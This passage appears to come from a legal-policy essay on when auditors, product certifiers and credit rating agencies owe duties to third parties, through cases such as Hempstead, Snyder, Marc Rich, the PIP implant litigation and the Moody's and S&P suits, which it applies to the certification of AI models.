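Chief Justice Lucas stressed that an auditor plays a secondary role, because the client writes the accounts, supplies most of the information and decides who sees the report. Yet if the client fails, the auditor may be the only party left with money. It could then face claims for all the money lent to or invested in the company, an amount that may be far out of proportion to the auditor's fault.

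Lucas also doubted that the audit had caused the investors' losses. The investors included company insiders and venture capitalists who hoped to make a large profit quickly when Osborne sold shares to the public. Osborne failed after production problems with a new model and competition from IBM. Lucas found it hard to believe that a $3 million loss on $68 million of sales would have deterred these investors.

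Such investors could also protect themselves by checking the accounts, commissioning their own audit, demanding better terms or asking the auditor to accept responsibility to them directly. They could spread their money across several companies so that one bad audit would not ruin them. Lucas thought that letting them sue instead would turn auditors into insurers of bad investments.

The majority doubted that a wider duty would make audits much better, and quoted the legal economist Daniel Fischel's argument that an auditor's incentive to be careful depends on how much care reduces its chance of liability. Suppose damages would be $30 million, and a careless auditor has a 30% chance of having to pay them. If a careful auditor's chance is 10%, care saves $6 million in expected damages. But if juries tend to blame the auditor whenever a client fails, the careful auditor's chance might be 25%,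 and care would save only $1.5 million. The careful auditor would still face $7.5 million in expected damages, so it might raise its fees or turn the client away. The majority feared that auditors would avoid young industries in which many companies fail.

This is a good reason to worry about inaccurate verdicts, but clearer standards of care might reduce them without taking away anyone's right to sue. The majority also had no data showing that auditors had withdrawn from states with a wider duty.

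### The case for a wider duty

Justice Kennard argued in dissent that companies buy audits mainly to persuade outsiders to lend or invest. Arthur Young had delivered 100 printed copies of its opinion to Osborne. She thought it strange to hold that the auditor owed no duty to the people whose trust the audit was meant to win.

She also argued that the client's right to sue does little to deter carelessness, because an error in the client's accounts usually harms the people who rely on them rather than the client. If those people cannot sue, an auditor has little fear of paying damages for poor work. Her argument is even stronger in New York, which combines the near-privity test with a rule that often stops a failed company's liquidator from suing over fraud by its managers. A private company's careless auditor may then face no realistic claim from anyone.

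Kennard accepted that liability to foreseeable users was indeterminate but denied that it was limitless. Accounts go out of date within a few years, the client's size limits how much it can borrow or raise, and each claimant has to prove that it relied on the audit. If liability were still too large, legislators could cap it, for example at a percentage of the client's reported net worth.

Federal law already does something similar when a company registers shares for sale to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the auditor over a false statement it certified in the registration documents, even if they had no dealings with it, and without proving negligence. The auditor can escape liability by proving that it investigated reasonably, and damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering. Ordinary lenders do not have this protection. In *Westpac Banking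 Corp. v. Deschamps* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals held that a lender with no link to the accountants could not sue them for negligence merely because securities law might make the accountants liable to the public.

Kennard also reasoned that if New Jersey's wider duty had done serious harm, the state's legislature would have abolished it. The legislature largely did so three years later, but the state's society of accountants had spent heavily on lobbying for the change, so the abolition does not prove that the duty had done serious harm. Studies that compare American states are better evidence of how such a duty affects audit quality.

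### Users who cannot inspect what they buy

The argument that users can protect themselves applies well to a venture capitalist with a seat on the board, but it is much weaker for a small company that buys a certified AI model to detect fraudulent invoices. The developer is unlikely to let every customer send in its own auditors. A large bank might persuade the certifier to accept responsibility to it directly, but the small company probably could not.

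The majority's doubts about causation are also somewhat weaker for AI assessments. Osborne's investors knew a great deal about the company besides its audited accounts. If a customer knows almost nothing about a model except that it passed an assessment, its claim that it would not have bought the model without the certificate may well be true.

Other arguments for a narrow duty still hold. The developer builds the model and controls much of what the certifier sees. There may also be more possible claimants than in any audit case, because thousands of companies can use the same model and suffer from the same flaw. But a cap on total damages would address the concern about the number of claimants while letting users who couldn't check the model recover something.

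Section 552 may help some of them as it stands. When someone has a public duty to give information, the section extends liability to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A court might apply this rule to a legally required certificate, but it would first have to decide that the certifier owes such a duty and that the law is meant to protect users from financial loss.

These tests do little to help people who never relied on the certificate. If a certified hiring tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, she may lose months of wages, but she probably never knew the tool was certified.

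## Is a certifier liable when a certified product injures people?

People injured by a certified product usually have a better chance of successfully suing the certifier than lenders who relied on a bad audit have of successfully suing the auditor. Judges worry less about unlimited claims in injury cases, because an exploding fire extinguisher injures only the people near it. Injured people also have fewer ways to protect themselves than lenders and investors do.

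A manufacturer can be strictly liable for injuries from a defective product. Courts have generally refused to extend this rule to certifiers, which do not make the product. Victims therefore usually have to prove that the certifier was negligent, and they must first show that it owed them a duty of care.

### Taking on a safety job

American courts often start with section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the same summary of American law that contains the section 552 test for auditors. Section 324A covers anyone who does work for a client, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third party. If they do the work carelessly and the third party suffers physical harm, they may be liable. The California Court of Appeal's *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003) quotes three further conditions, of which the victim has to meet only one:

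1. the carelessness increased the risk of harm,
2. the defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the victim, or
3. the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the defendant's work.

Suppose the owner of an office block hires an inspector who carelessly passes a lift with a worn cable, and the lift falls. An injured passenger could meet the second condition if the owner had a legal duty to check the lift and left that job to the inspector. She could meet the third if the owner had cancelled its own checks because of the inspector's report. She would not need to have known about the inspector.

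The first condition is harder to apply because the inspector did not damage the cable. A court could compare the actual risk with the risk after a careful inspection, in which case almost any careless inspection increases the risk. Or it could compare the actual risk with the risk if nobody had inspected the lift, in which case a useless inspection increases the risk only if it kept the lift in service.

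Section 324A covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a job applicant whom a certified hiring tool wrongly rejects.

### The extinguisher and the shoes

In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at an apartment building in Virginia when a co-worker's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. The extinguisher carried a label from Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), the testing organisation that UL Solutions grew out of. UL argued that it owed Hempstead nothing because it had no contract with him. It also argued that it did not approve designs and only checked whether products met its standards.

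In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a federal district court in Delaware rejected both arguments. The judge found no earlier decision on whether a testing company was liable to strangers, so he had to predict what a Virginia court would do. He thought it would probably follow section 324A. He compared the risk to Hempstead with what the risk would have been if the approval had been careful, which made the first condition easy to meet.

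UL's approval had also helped put the extinguisher in the building. The local fire code required apartment buildings to have suitable extinguishers, and let the official in charge treat a listing by UL or another recognised laboratory as proof that a model was suitable.

The judge assumed for the sake of argument that UL had been careless, without finding that it had, and sent the case to trial. UL blamed the explosion on the manufacturer's poor brazing of the metal. If UL could prove that the design was sound but badly built, its approval of the design would not have caused the injury.

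Two years later, the California Court of Appeal reached a similar result by different reasoning in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). Hanberry said she bought a pair of shoes because they carried the Good Housekeeping seal, and slipped in them on her kitchen floor the same day. Hearst, which published *Good Housekeeping*, told readers it satisfied itself that the products advertised in the magazine were "good ones". She alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

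The court held that a company that endorses a product for its own profit must take ordinary care before doing so. Hearst had "loaned its reputation" to help sell the shoes, and its seal implied that someone with expertise had examined them independently. Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion, and that it had promised only a replacement or refund. The court rejected both arguments because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested expert so that people would act on its opinion, and because a promise to replace bad shoes did not limit its liability for injuries.

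But the court refused to make Hearst strictly liable. Hearst had claimed at most to have tested samples, and strict liability would have made it pay even if a factory mistake had ruined just one pair of shoes. This reason is weaker for software, since every copy of a program normally contains the same flaw.

Like the Delaware court, the California court decided only whether the case could continue. Hearst could still argue that new shoes are often slippery and that Hanberry should have known it. The decision also doesn't cover every publisher that sells advertising. In the California Court of Appeal's *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a reader lost a suit against a magazine over a product it had advertised but not endorsed. The court called *Hanberry* the only reported California decision that held a publisher liable for an advertised product.

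A certifier can also be liable for keeping a bad product on its list. *Dekens* describes an earlier case about the International Association of Plumbing and Mechanical Officials, which tested plumbing products and published a directory of those that passed. Building inspectors would not accept pipes without its logo. The association left one brand of plastic pipe in its directory for eight months after tests had proved the pipe did not meet its standards, and finally removed it because the manufacturer had not paid its inspection fees. In the meantime, a builder installed the pipe in an apartment complex in Sacramento, where it decayed and caused serious damage. The court held that the association had taken on a duty to the complex's owners to inspect manufacturers and remove those that broke the rules.

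### A danger nobody asked the certifier to test

*Dekens* shows how a certifier can avoid liability. Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, which some of the appliances contained. Many such appliances carried the UL mark, and his family argued that UL had certified them as safe.

The California Court of Appeal held that UL had never taken on the job of protecting him from asbestos. UL's engineers tested appliances for dangers such as fire, electric shock and sharp edges. Section 324A covers only the task a defendant took on, so the court did not need to consider the three further conditions.

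This was a fair description of UL's tests, but customers may have understood the mark differently. UL said on its website that it tested for "public safety". At a congressional hearing on hair dryers in 1979, its representatives said that listing a product meant they had investigated "all foreseeable hazards", and that they used a disclaimer for hazards they could not assess, such as toxicity. UL had considered a test for how much asbestos a hair dryer released, but it decided that it could not judge the medical meaning of the results and proposed to ban asbestos that might escape from the dryers.

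The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006). British geologists had tested well water in Bangladesh for various substances but not for arsenic, and a man who later fell ill from arsenic sued the council responsible for the geologists. The judges held that the council owed him no duty of care, because it had no control over the water supply and reporting on some properties of the water did not make it responsible for all of them.

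These decisions protect certifiers from becoming insurers against every danger in a product. But they also give certifiers a reason to promise less, which leaves the public to notice that a familiar mark does not cover the most important danger.

### Writing the standard

A certifying body can also cause harm by setting a standard too low. In August 1984 William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey and received blood infected with HIV. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB) wrote the standards that the local blood bank followed and inspected the bank each year, but it did not collect or supply the blood.

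No direct test for HIV was available yet, but blood banks could use indirect ones, such as testing donated blood for antibodies to hepatitis B, which many people at high risk of AIDS carried. A federal task force had proposed this kind of testing in January 1983, but the AABB opposed it, arguing that the tests cost too much and would exclude too many healthy donors. A jury found the AABB negligent for not recommending the tests and held it responsible for 30% of Snyder's $1.35 million in losses, or $405,000.

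In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the award, relying heavily on the association's power over its members. State officials accepted the association's inspections in place of their own when they renewed licences, so a blood bank that failed one could lose the right to operate. The local bank's director called the association's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center", and he and its medical director testified that the bank would have used a test if the association had recommended it. Their testimony made causation much easier to prove than in most negligence cases.

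The association had also told the public that the chance of catching AIDS from a transfusion was remote and that its members were taking every precaution. Snyder did not have to show that he had read these statements. The court reasoned that a patient cannot check a stranger's blood and has to rely on those who set the rules.

The AABB replied that it had only taken one side in a scientific debate, and this argument had some support. In April 1984 officials at the US Food and Drug Administration thought it unwise to adopt only the hepatitis test. That July most members of an expert study group, including the AABB, rejected the test, although a minority thought it would exclude 60 to 80% of high-risk donors. The court answered that a foreseeable danger creates a duty of care even before the evidence is conclusive.

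Justice Garibaldi, the only dissenter, thought a body doing quasi-governmental work should be liable only if it acted in bad faith. The majority saw the body as a private association that protected the interests of a billion-dollar industry, made its decisions in closed meetings and answered to no public authority. The association had sought the power to set standards, and no law required it to put the public first.

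Both sides had a point. A jury that knows how the AIDS epidemic developed may find it hard to judge what a careful expert would have done in 1984. But if good faith were enough to avoid liability, a standard-setter could choose the cheaper rule without much fear of having to pay damages. The English Court of Appeal also imposed a duty of care on a standard-setter in *Watson v British Boxing Board of Control* (2000), after a boxer suffered brain damage in a fight where the board's rules had not provided for immediate ringside resuscitation.

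### A home-built aircraft and a cracked ship

In England, whether a certifier is liable can depend on the type of harm. *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), published in Lloyd's Law Reports, concerns a man who built an aircraft from a kit. An inspector approved the work, and a flying association issued the fitness certificate that the aircraft legally needed to fly. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and the aircraft crashed and injured a passenger.

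The Court of Appeal held that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse thought that settled law already covered careless conduct that foreseeably injures someone, so the judges did not need to ask again whether a duty would be fair. He saw the certifiers as trying to apply limits taken from cases about financial loss. If they had succeeded, a passenger injured because of a careless certificate could have had no claim against the people who issued it.

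Three years earlier, the House of Lords had reached the opposite result in *Marc Rich & Co. A.G. v. Bishop Rock Marine Co. Ltd* (1995), a case about cargo. The *Nicholas H*, a bulk carrier, developed cracks in its hull and stopped near San Juan, Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese classification society NKK first called for permanent repairs but then allowed the ship to sail after temporary ones. It sank within days. According to i-law, a legal information service, the cargo's owner claimed $6 million, but the contract limited the shipowner's liability to $500,000 under international rules for carrying goods by sea. The cargo owner settled with the shipowner for that amount and sued NKK for the rest.

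The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless and asked only whether NKK owed the cargo owner a duty. They decided that it did not, with only Lord Lloyd dissenting (Magrath 1995, *Ship surveyor not liable to cargo owner*). The rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who both bought insurance on that basis. A claim against NKK would have upset that division and added another layer of insurance. The majority also feared that classification societies, which exist to promote safety at sea, might avoid the riskiest ships if they faced such claims.

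The cargo in *Marc Rich* sank with the *Nicholas H*, so the loss was physical damage, not pure economic loss. The Independent's *No duty owed to cargo owner* (1994) reported that the Court of Appeal had said in that case that the requirements for a duty were the same for both kinds of loss. But Lord Justice Hobhouse held in *Perrett* that *Marc Rich* had no bearing on personal injuries. If a sailor had drowned when the ship sank, his family would therefore have had a much stronger claim than the cargo owner for the same mistake by the surveyor.

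This difference makes some sense, because the cargo owner could have insured its ore or bargained for a higher limit, while a passenger in a small aircraft usually does neither. But it also means that the surveyor's carelessness might cost his employer nothing when it destroys millions of dollars of property but injures no one.

### Two oil spills

Oil spills damage coasts and the livelihoods of people who have no contract with anyone on the ship. An international treaty directs most claims to the shipowner, who must carry insurance, and shields many other parties from claims unless they acted intentionally or recklessly.

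The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. RINA, an Italian classification society, had renewed the ship's certificate despite severe corrosion. French courts convicted RINA of a pollution offence and fined it €175,000. In 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld the conviction. It also left RINA liable to the spill's victims, together with the oil company Total and the ship's owners and managers, for about €200 million in damages. The court held that RINA could not rely on the treaty's protection because it had been reckless.

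Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the classification society that had certified the tanker *Prestige*, in New York for about $1 billion after the ship broke up off Galicia in November 2002. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Spain's claim because Spain did not have enough evidence that the society had been reckless. The judges avoided deciding whether a classification society owes any duty to a coastal state.

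Both courts therefore looked for more than ordinary carelessness. Recklessness is hard to prove, and a classification society that expects to pay only for reckless inspections has less reason to improve mediocre ones. But the worst inspections can still be expensive. RINA was liable for a share of a €200 million bill, and it also got a criminal record.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at the implant factory

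Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. It supplied hundreds of thousands of women worldwide and went into liquidation in 2010, after regulators discovered the fraud. Many of the women looked for someone else to sue, most obviously TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

PIP had chosen and paid TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, the type of organisation that also assesses some AI systems under the EU's AI Act. European law required a notified body's approval before a manufacturer could put the CE mark on implants and sell them in the EU. TÜV reviewed PIP's design documents and quality control system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It did not test the implants or look at business records. PIP's founder later admitted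 that his staff hid the evidence before inspectors came.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Langenbucher recounts her argument that a surprise visit or a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The claim against PwC over Colonial Bank was similar, in that a simple request for files might have exposed the fraud there too.

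Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required of TÜV. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the legal requirements, the notified body had to do whatever was necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that these obligations existed partly to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether a patient could sue when a notified body breached them.

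### Opposite answers in Germany and France

Schmitt lost. In June 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof held that TÜV had met its obligations and had been entitled to rely on PIP's documents.

French courts at first disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the ruling in 2015. The Cour de cassation reopened the case in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent, although it did not accept every woman's claim. French law has a general rule that people are liable for harm they cause by their *faute*, or fault, so the women did not have to fit their claims into a special category for certifiers.

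A reasonable argument supports the German result. European rules described the notified body's job, and its fee reflected that. If a court later adds checks that nobody asked for, the notified body cannot know in advance how much work is enough. PIP had also lied to TÜV for years.

But if a notified body only has to read the documents a manufacturer gives it, it can pass a dishonest manufacturer and still meet its legal duty, so it has no reason to fear damages, however many people are hurt. The case for liability is strongest when a cheap check would have caught the fraud. PIP must have been buying far less medical silicone than its declared production required, and its invoices could have shown this.

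European law has since started requiring notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits, so a body that skips one can no longer argue that the visit wasn't required. This change probably clarified the standard of care more than either country's judgments did.

The Bundesgerichtshof also softened its position in 2020. It held that patients cannot sue a notified body under its contract with the manufacturer but may have a claim in tort, depending on the facts. German law makes a person liable for breaking a rule that exists to protect others, and the rules for notified bodies can qualify. A future claimant can therefore sue in tort, but she has to prove that the notified body broke one of those rules.

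Even a favourable judgment did not bring quick compensation. The Paris ruling came eleven years after the scandal broke, and the court still had to work out what each woman had lost. Schmitt got nothing from TÜV, and German patients had trouble claiming from PIP's insurer, Allianz, because its policy covered only injuries treated in France. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice refused to treat this limit as illegal discrimination based on nationality. Whether a woman could get compensation depended largely on where she had her operation and where she sued.

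Langenbucher attributes the split between Germany and France to leaving liability to national law. The split also weakens the threat of liability for certifiers. Suppose one careless approval injures 1,000 people in each of two countries, with losses of €20,000 per person. The certifier must pay €40 million if courts in both countries hold it liable, but €20 million if only one country's courts do. In the second case, it would rationally count only the €20 million when deciding how much to spend on inspections.

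### The Brumadinho dam

In January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, and the mud killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified the dam as stable in 2018.

Investigators later released emails in which the subsidiary's engineers worried that the dam would fail the required calculation and that Vale would press them to sign anyway. If a court accepts that reading, the case is closer to a knowingly false certificate than to the PIP case, in which the client deceived the certifier. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility. Brazilian prosecutors criminally charged 16 people, including TÜV SÜD staff, and both companies.

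Relatives of the dead and the town of Brumadinho also sued TÜV SÜD's parent company in Munich, where the regional court held its first hearing in September 2021. The physical harm is clear, but the claimants must show that the certificate contributed to it, for example because Vale or the regulator would have acted if the engineers had refused to sign. They must also show that the German parent is responsible for its Brazilian subsidiary's work. If the parent is not responsible, a large certification group could earn fees from dangerous work abroad while risking only the money it keeps in a local company.

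### Which facts matter most

The English and American cases about duty differ in only a few important facts.

| What failed | Did use depend on the certifier's approval or standards? | Did the victim have to show personal reliance? | Was the danger part of the job? | Duty of care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery shoes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire extinguisher | Largely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appliances with asbestos | Not decided | Not decided | No | No |
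| Infected blood | Largely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Home-built aircraft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's cargo | Largely | No | Yes | No |

Hanberry's reliance on the seal mattered because the shoes could have been sold without it, so she had to say that it persuaded her to buy them. When a product cannot easily reach people without an approval, the victim's beliefs matter much less, because the approval exposed her to the danger whether or not she knew the product had been approved. Bystanders therefore have a better chance of winning a suit against a certifier whose approval the law requires than against one that sells an optional label.

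A certifier that controls a product's release does not always owe a duty. There was none in the *Nicholas H*, where the claim involved no injuries and the law of the sea already set out who should bear the loss. Even when a certifier owes a duty, the victim can still lose. TÜV Rheinland controlled whether PIP could sell its implants in Europe, and the rules it applied were meant to protect patients, but Schmitt lost because the German court thought TÜV had done what those rules required.

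Of the facts that affect its liability, a certifier has the most influence over the scope of its job. UL avoided liability for asbestos because it had tested for other dangers. Hearst had vaguely promised that products were "good ones", which made it harder to claim that it had checked very little. If a certifier tests an AI system only for bias but calls it "safe", and the system injures someone, a court may hold the certifier to the broader promise.

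## Can a certifier defend its rating as free speech?

A certifier that is sued may also argue that its certificate was only an opinion, which the law protects. Credit rating agencies have used this defence with some success in the United States. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Fitch and other agencies grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA for the safest down to "junk". They argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees freedom of speech and of the press, protects a rating as it would a newspaper editorial. Education Week (1996) quoted Moody's president as saying that the company's "livelihood depends upon" this protection.

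The agencies used to work much more like newspapers. Before 1975, they rated companies from public information without being asked and charged investors to read the ratings, according to the Southern District of New York's decision in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co* (2009). Borrowers now pay for most ratings. Ratings also gained legal weight, because many regulated institutions could buy only securities that an officially recognised agency had rated highly.

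### A bond sale in Colorado

In October 1993 a school district in Jefferson County, Colorado, sold bonds to refinance its debts at a lower interest rate. It had used Moody's before, but this time it hired two other agencies to rate the bonds. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's told its subscribers that the outlook for the district's debt was "negative", partly because of past underfunding by the state and a new limit on tax increases. Orders stopped, several buyers cancelled, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which it said cost it $769,000. The district sued, claiming that Moody's had relied on financial information more than a year old and was punishing it for hiring other agencies.

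The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case. As Henry (1999) explained in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc*, the First Amendment protects an opinion on a matter of public concern unless it states or implies something that could be proved false. Two analysts can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a borrower is creditworthy, because one worries more about legal changes and the other gives more weight to rising property values. The district did not dispute the facts Moody's had given and could not identify anything false that the article implied. Moody's motive made no difference, since the First Amendment protects opinions even when the speaker is spiteful.

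But calling something an opinion does not automatically protect it. Henry compared Moody's to a lawyer who sells an opinion on who owns a piece of land, and warned that the label "opinion" would not excuse any materially false parts. If an AI certifier wrote, "In our opinion, the model refused 98% of dangerous requests", anyone with the test records could check the claim. A statement that the model is "trustworthy" is much harder to disprove, though buyers may care more about it.

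If the claimant is a public figure, it must also prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term does not refer to spite. The claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than in most civil cases, that the publisher at least had serious doubts about the statement.

### A client that paid for its rating

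In 1999 Compuware, a software company, asked Moody's to rate its ability to repay a $900 million credit line. Moody's charged $225,000. In August 2002 Moody's cut the rating by two levels, to the highest grade of junk. Compuware had $270 million in cash and no outstanding loans, but its revenue was falling and it was in a legal fight with IBM, whose products its software depended on. Compuware sued Moody's for defamation and for breaking an implied promise to do the work with reasonable skill.

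The Sixth Circuit rejected both claims. Batchelder (2007), in *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc*, called a rating a "predictive opinion" that depends on a subjective weighing of complex factors, so nobody could prove it false. By two votes to one, the court also required Compuware to prove actual malice to win its contract claim. The majority thought the company's real complaint was damage to its reputation, and that it was using contract law to avoid the strict rules on defamation. The majority limited this holding to contracts only for publishing an opinion, and said a client could still sue if the agency broke an express term.

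Judge Rogers dissented on the contract claim. He pointed out that Moody's could now base a rating on anything it liked, and a paying client would have no recourse unless Moody's acted with malice. In his view, people can agree to limits on their speech that the government could not impose, and by taking the job, Moody's had accepted a duty to be careful.

Rogers has the better argument on deterrence. An agency that barely investigates may never develop serious doubts, so the actual malice standard can protect the laziest work. The majority would have made an exception for an agency that deliberately avoided the truth, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. In the earlier example, a claim against the certifier had a 25% chance of succeeding, so the overall chance of liability was 5%. If having to prove actual malice reduced the claim's chance of success to 5%, the overall chance would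 fall to 1%. The certifier's expected damages would drop from $1.5 million to $300,000, far below the $1 million it stood to gain from a wrongful approval.

However, the school district and Compuware both complained that Moody's had been too harsh. If borrowers could easily sue over low ratings, agencies would have another reason to give high ones. Likewise, certifiers would have another reason to approve models if developers could easily sue over refusals. Protecting agencies and certifiers from such suits makes it safer for them to be honest, but protecting them from investors and users who relied on a wrongful approval makes it safer to give one dishonestly.

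### Ratings for a select group of investors

The Supreme Court had already given less protection to credit reports with a small audience. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting firm told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, but only a former employee had. The contractor did not have to prove actual malice, because a confidential report to a few businesses was not a matter of public concern.

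Lower courts have also disagreed about whether rating agencies count as journalists, who can often refuse to hand over their notes to a court. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told the House Financial Services Committee that judges had granted this privilege to Moody's and S&P but refused it to Fitch. In Fitch's case, the Second Circuit noted in 2003 that the agency mainly rated deals for its own clients and had helped design the deal in dispute.

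This kind of involvement became common before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks set up structured investment vehicles (SIVs), companies that borrowed by selling mostly short-term notes and invested the money in longer-term assets, including bonds backed by risky mortgages. Investors in one SIV, Cheyne, sued Morgan Stanley, Moody's and S&P after it collapsed. Its safest notes had received the same top ratings as US government debt. The investors alleged that the rating agencies had helped design Cheyne and that the agencies' pay depended on giving it the desired ratings.

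Judge Shira Scheindlin allowed the fraud claims to continue in 2009. She held that agencies do not get the same First Amendment protection when they give ratings to "a select group of investors rather than to the public at large" (Gass, Kim and Twiss 2010, *The Changing Landscape For Credit Rating Agencies*). She also said that claimants could challenge an opinion if the agency did not genuinely and reasonably believe it, or if the opinion had no basis in fact (ABC News' *Ruling*). The ruling did not let investors sue over ordinary carelessness, since a fraud claim already requires proof much like that for actual malice. The ruling mattered mainly because the agencies could no longer end the case by arguing that a rating is too subjective to be false.

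It is unclear how small a "select group" must be. In a related case, the agencies objected that the group was "fluid and indeterminate" and contained thousands of institutions, according to SDNY Blog's *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012). No higher court decided the question in the Cheyne case, because the parties settled in April 2013, two weeks before the trial (Robbins Geller).

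California's public pension fund, CalPERS, sued the rating agencies over Cheyne and two other SIVs. It had bought $1.3 billion of their notes, all with top ratings, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. It claimed negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to prove that the agencies knew the ratings were wrong. The agencies asked the courts to strike the claim under a state law that lets defendants quickly end weak lawsuits aimed at their speech on public issues.

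In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (2014), the California Court of Appeal agreed that the claim concerned such speech, but let it continue. California courts can treat a professional's opinion as a statement of fact if the professional has special knowledge and other people may reasonably rely on the opinion. The SIVs kept their exact assets secret from investors, while the agencies set requirements for those assets and could veto important changes. A former Moody's officer said the industry existed in a "shroud of secrecy". The court therefore reasoned that the ratings were partly predictions about repayment and partly claims about what the SIVs contained at the time, which could be true or false.

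The agencies settled before any trial could test this reasoning. S&P paid CalPERS $125 million in 2015, and Moody's paid $130 million in 2016. In 2012, however, the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over other securities. Ohio pension funds had claimed losses of $457 million on mortgage-backed securities that the three large agencies had rated (Orrick).

### The Australian councils

Australian courts ruled on a similar rating without having to consider anything like the First Amendment. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created a complicated investment that used borrowed money to bet that large companies would not default. S&P rated it AAA. Local councils in New South Wales bought it through a financial adviser and lost more than 90% of what they invested.

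S&P had relied on the bank's figure for how much a key market price fluctuated instead of calculating its own. The bank's figure was about half the true one. The trial judge, Jayne Jagot, found in 2012 that no reasonably competent agency would have given the investment a AAA rating. In *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia upheld her ruling that S&P was liable to the councils for negligence and misleading conduct, alongside the bank and the adviser.

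The court held that a AAA rating implied that S&P had reached its opinion with reasonable care and on reasonable grounds, even though S&P's disclaimers described ratings as opinions. S&P had no contract with the councils, but it knew that the bank had commissioned the rating to show to investors, who could not check it themselves. S&P's liability was also limited, because only people who bought this investment could claim, and they could lose only what they had put in.

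Jagot asked whether S&P had done its work properly, which she could judge from its models and emails even though the AAA rating was a forecast. Her question is much more useful for deterring careless approvals than the one an American court might have asked, which is whether anyone could prove the rating false.

### The US government's fraud case

The First Amendment does not protect deliberate fraud. In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion under a 1989 law on fraud that affects banks. It accused the agency of telling investors that its ratings were independent and objective while letting its desire for more business influence them. S&P replied that these statements were "puffery", meaning advertising too vague to rely on. A federal judge rejected this argument in July 2013. The defence was awkward for the industry because Moody's lawyers had boasted of the "proven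 objectivity" of its opinions in the Jefferson County case.

S&P also claimed that the government was punishing it for lowering the credit rating of the United States in 2011. It dropped this claim in February 2015, when it agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged that concern for its relationships with clients had influenced when it updated one of its rating models.

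The Justice Department said the payment exceeded S&P's profits from rating the relevant securities between 2002 and 2007. But an agency that would pay only slightly more than its profits, and only if caught, can still come out ahead on average. If it has a 50% chance of escaping punishment, the penalty has to be at least twice the profit to deter it, unless it also fears losing its reputation.

### When the agencies withheld their consent

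Congress tried to end the agencies' special treatment in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. The Act declared their work "fundamentally commercial in character" and said they should face the same standards of liability as auditors. It also made securities fraud claims against agencies easier to begin, but Langenbucher notes that this had a limited effect in practice.

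Another provision of Dodd-Frank repealed, in July 2010, an SEC rule that had exempted recognised rating agencies from liability under section 11 of the Securities Act since 1982. Section 11 lets investors sue auditors over offering documents without proving negligence. A rating agency sued under it could use the same defence as an auditor, that it had investigated reasonably, but would have to prove this in court after a rated security had failed.

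An issuer needs an expert's written consent to use the expert's opinion in these documents, and the agencies refused to give it. But the SEC required the offering documents for bonds backed by assets such as car loans to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Issuers could not meet both requirements, and the public market for new asset-backed bonds stalled.

The SEC gave way the day after the Act became law, when its staff told Ford's finance company that they would not object if it left the ratings out. The exemption was meant to last six months, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely. The new liability rule remained law, but the agencies avoided it by keeping their ratings out of the documents it covered. They went on selling ratings, which investors could read elsewhere. Economists later found that corporate bond ratings became more cautious after the Act, but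 not more accurate.

Part of the agencies' objection was reasonable. An auditor certifies accounts for a year that has ended, whereas a rating agency estimates the chance of a future default, and some bonds with good ratings will default even if the agency did everything right. But the SEC retreated because it could not quickly replace the agencies, and it would have been in the same position if their objection had been weak.

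### The European rule

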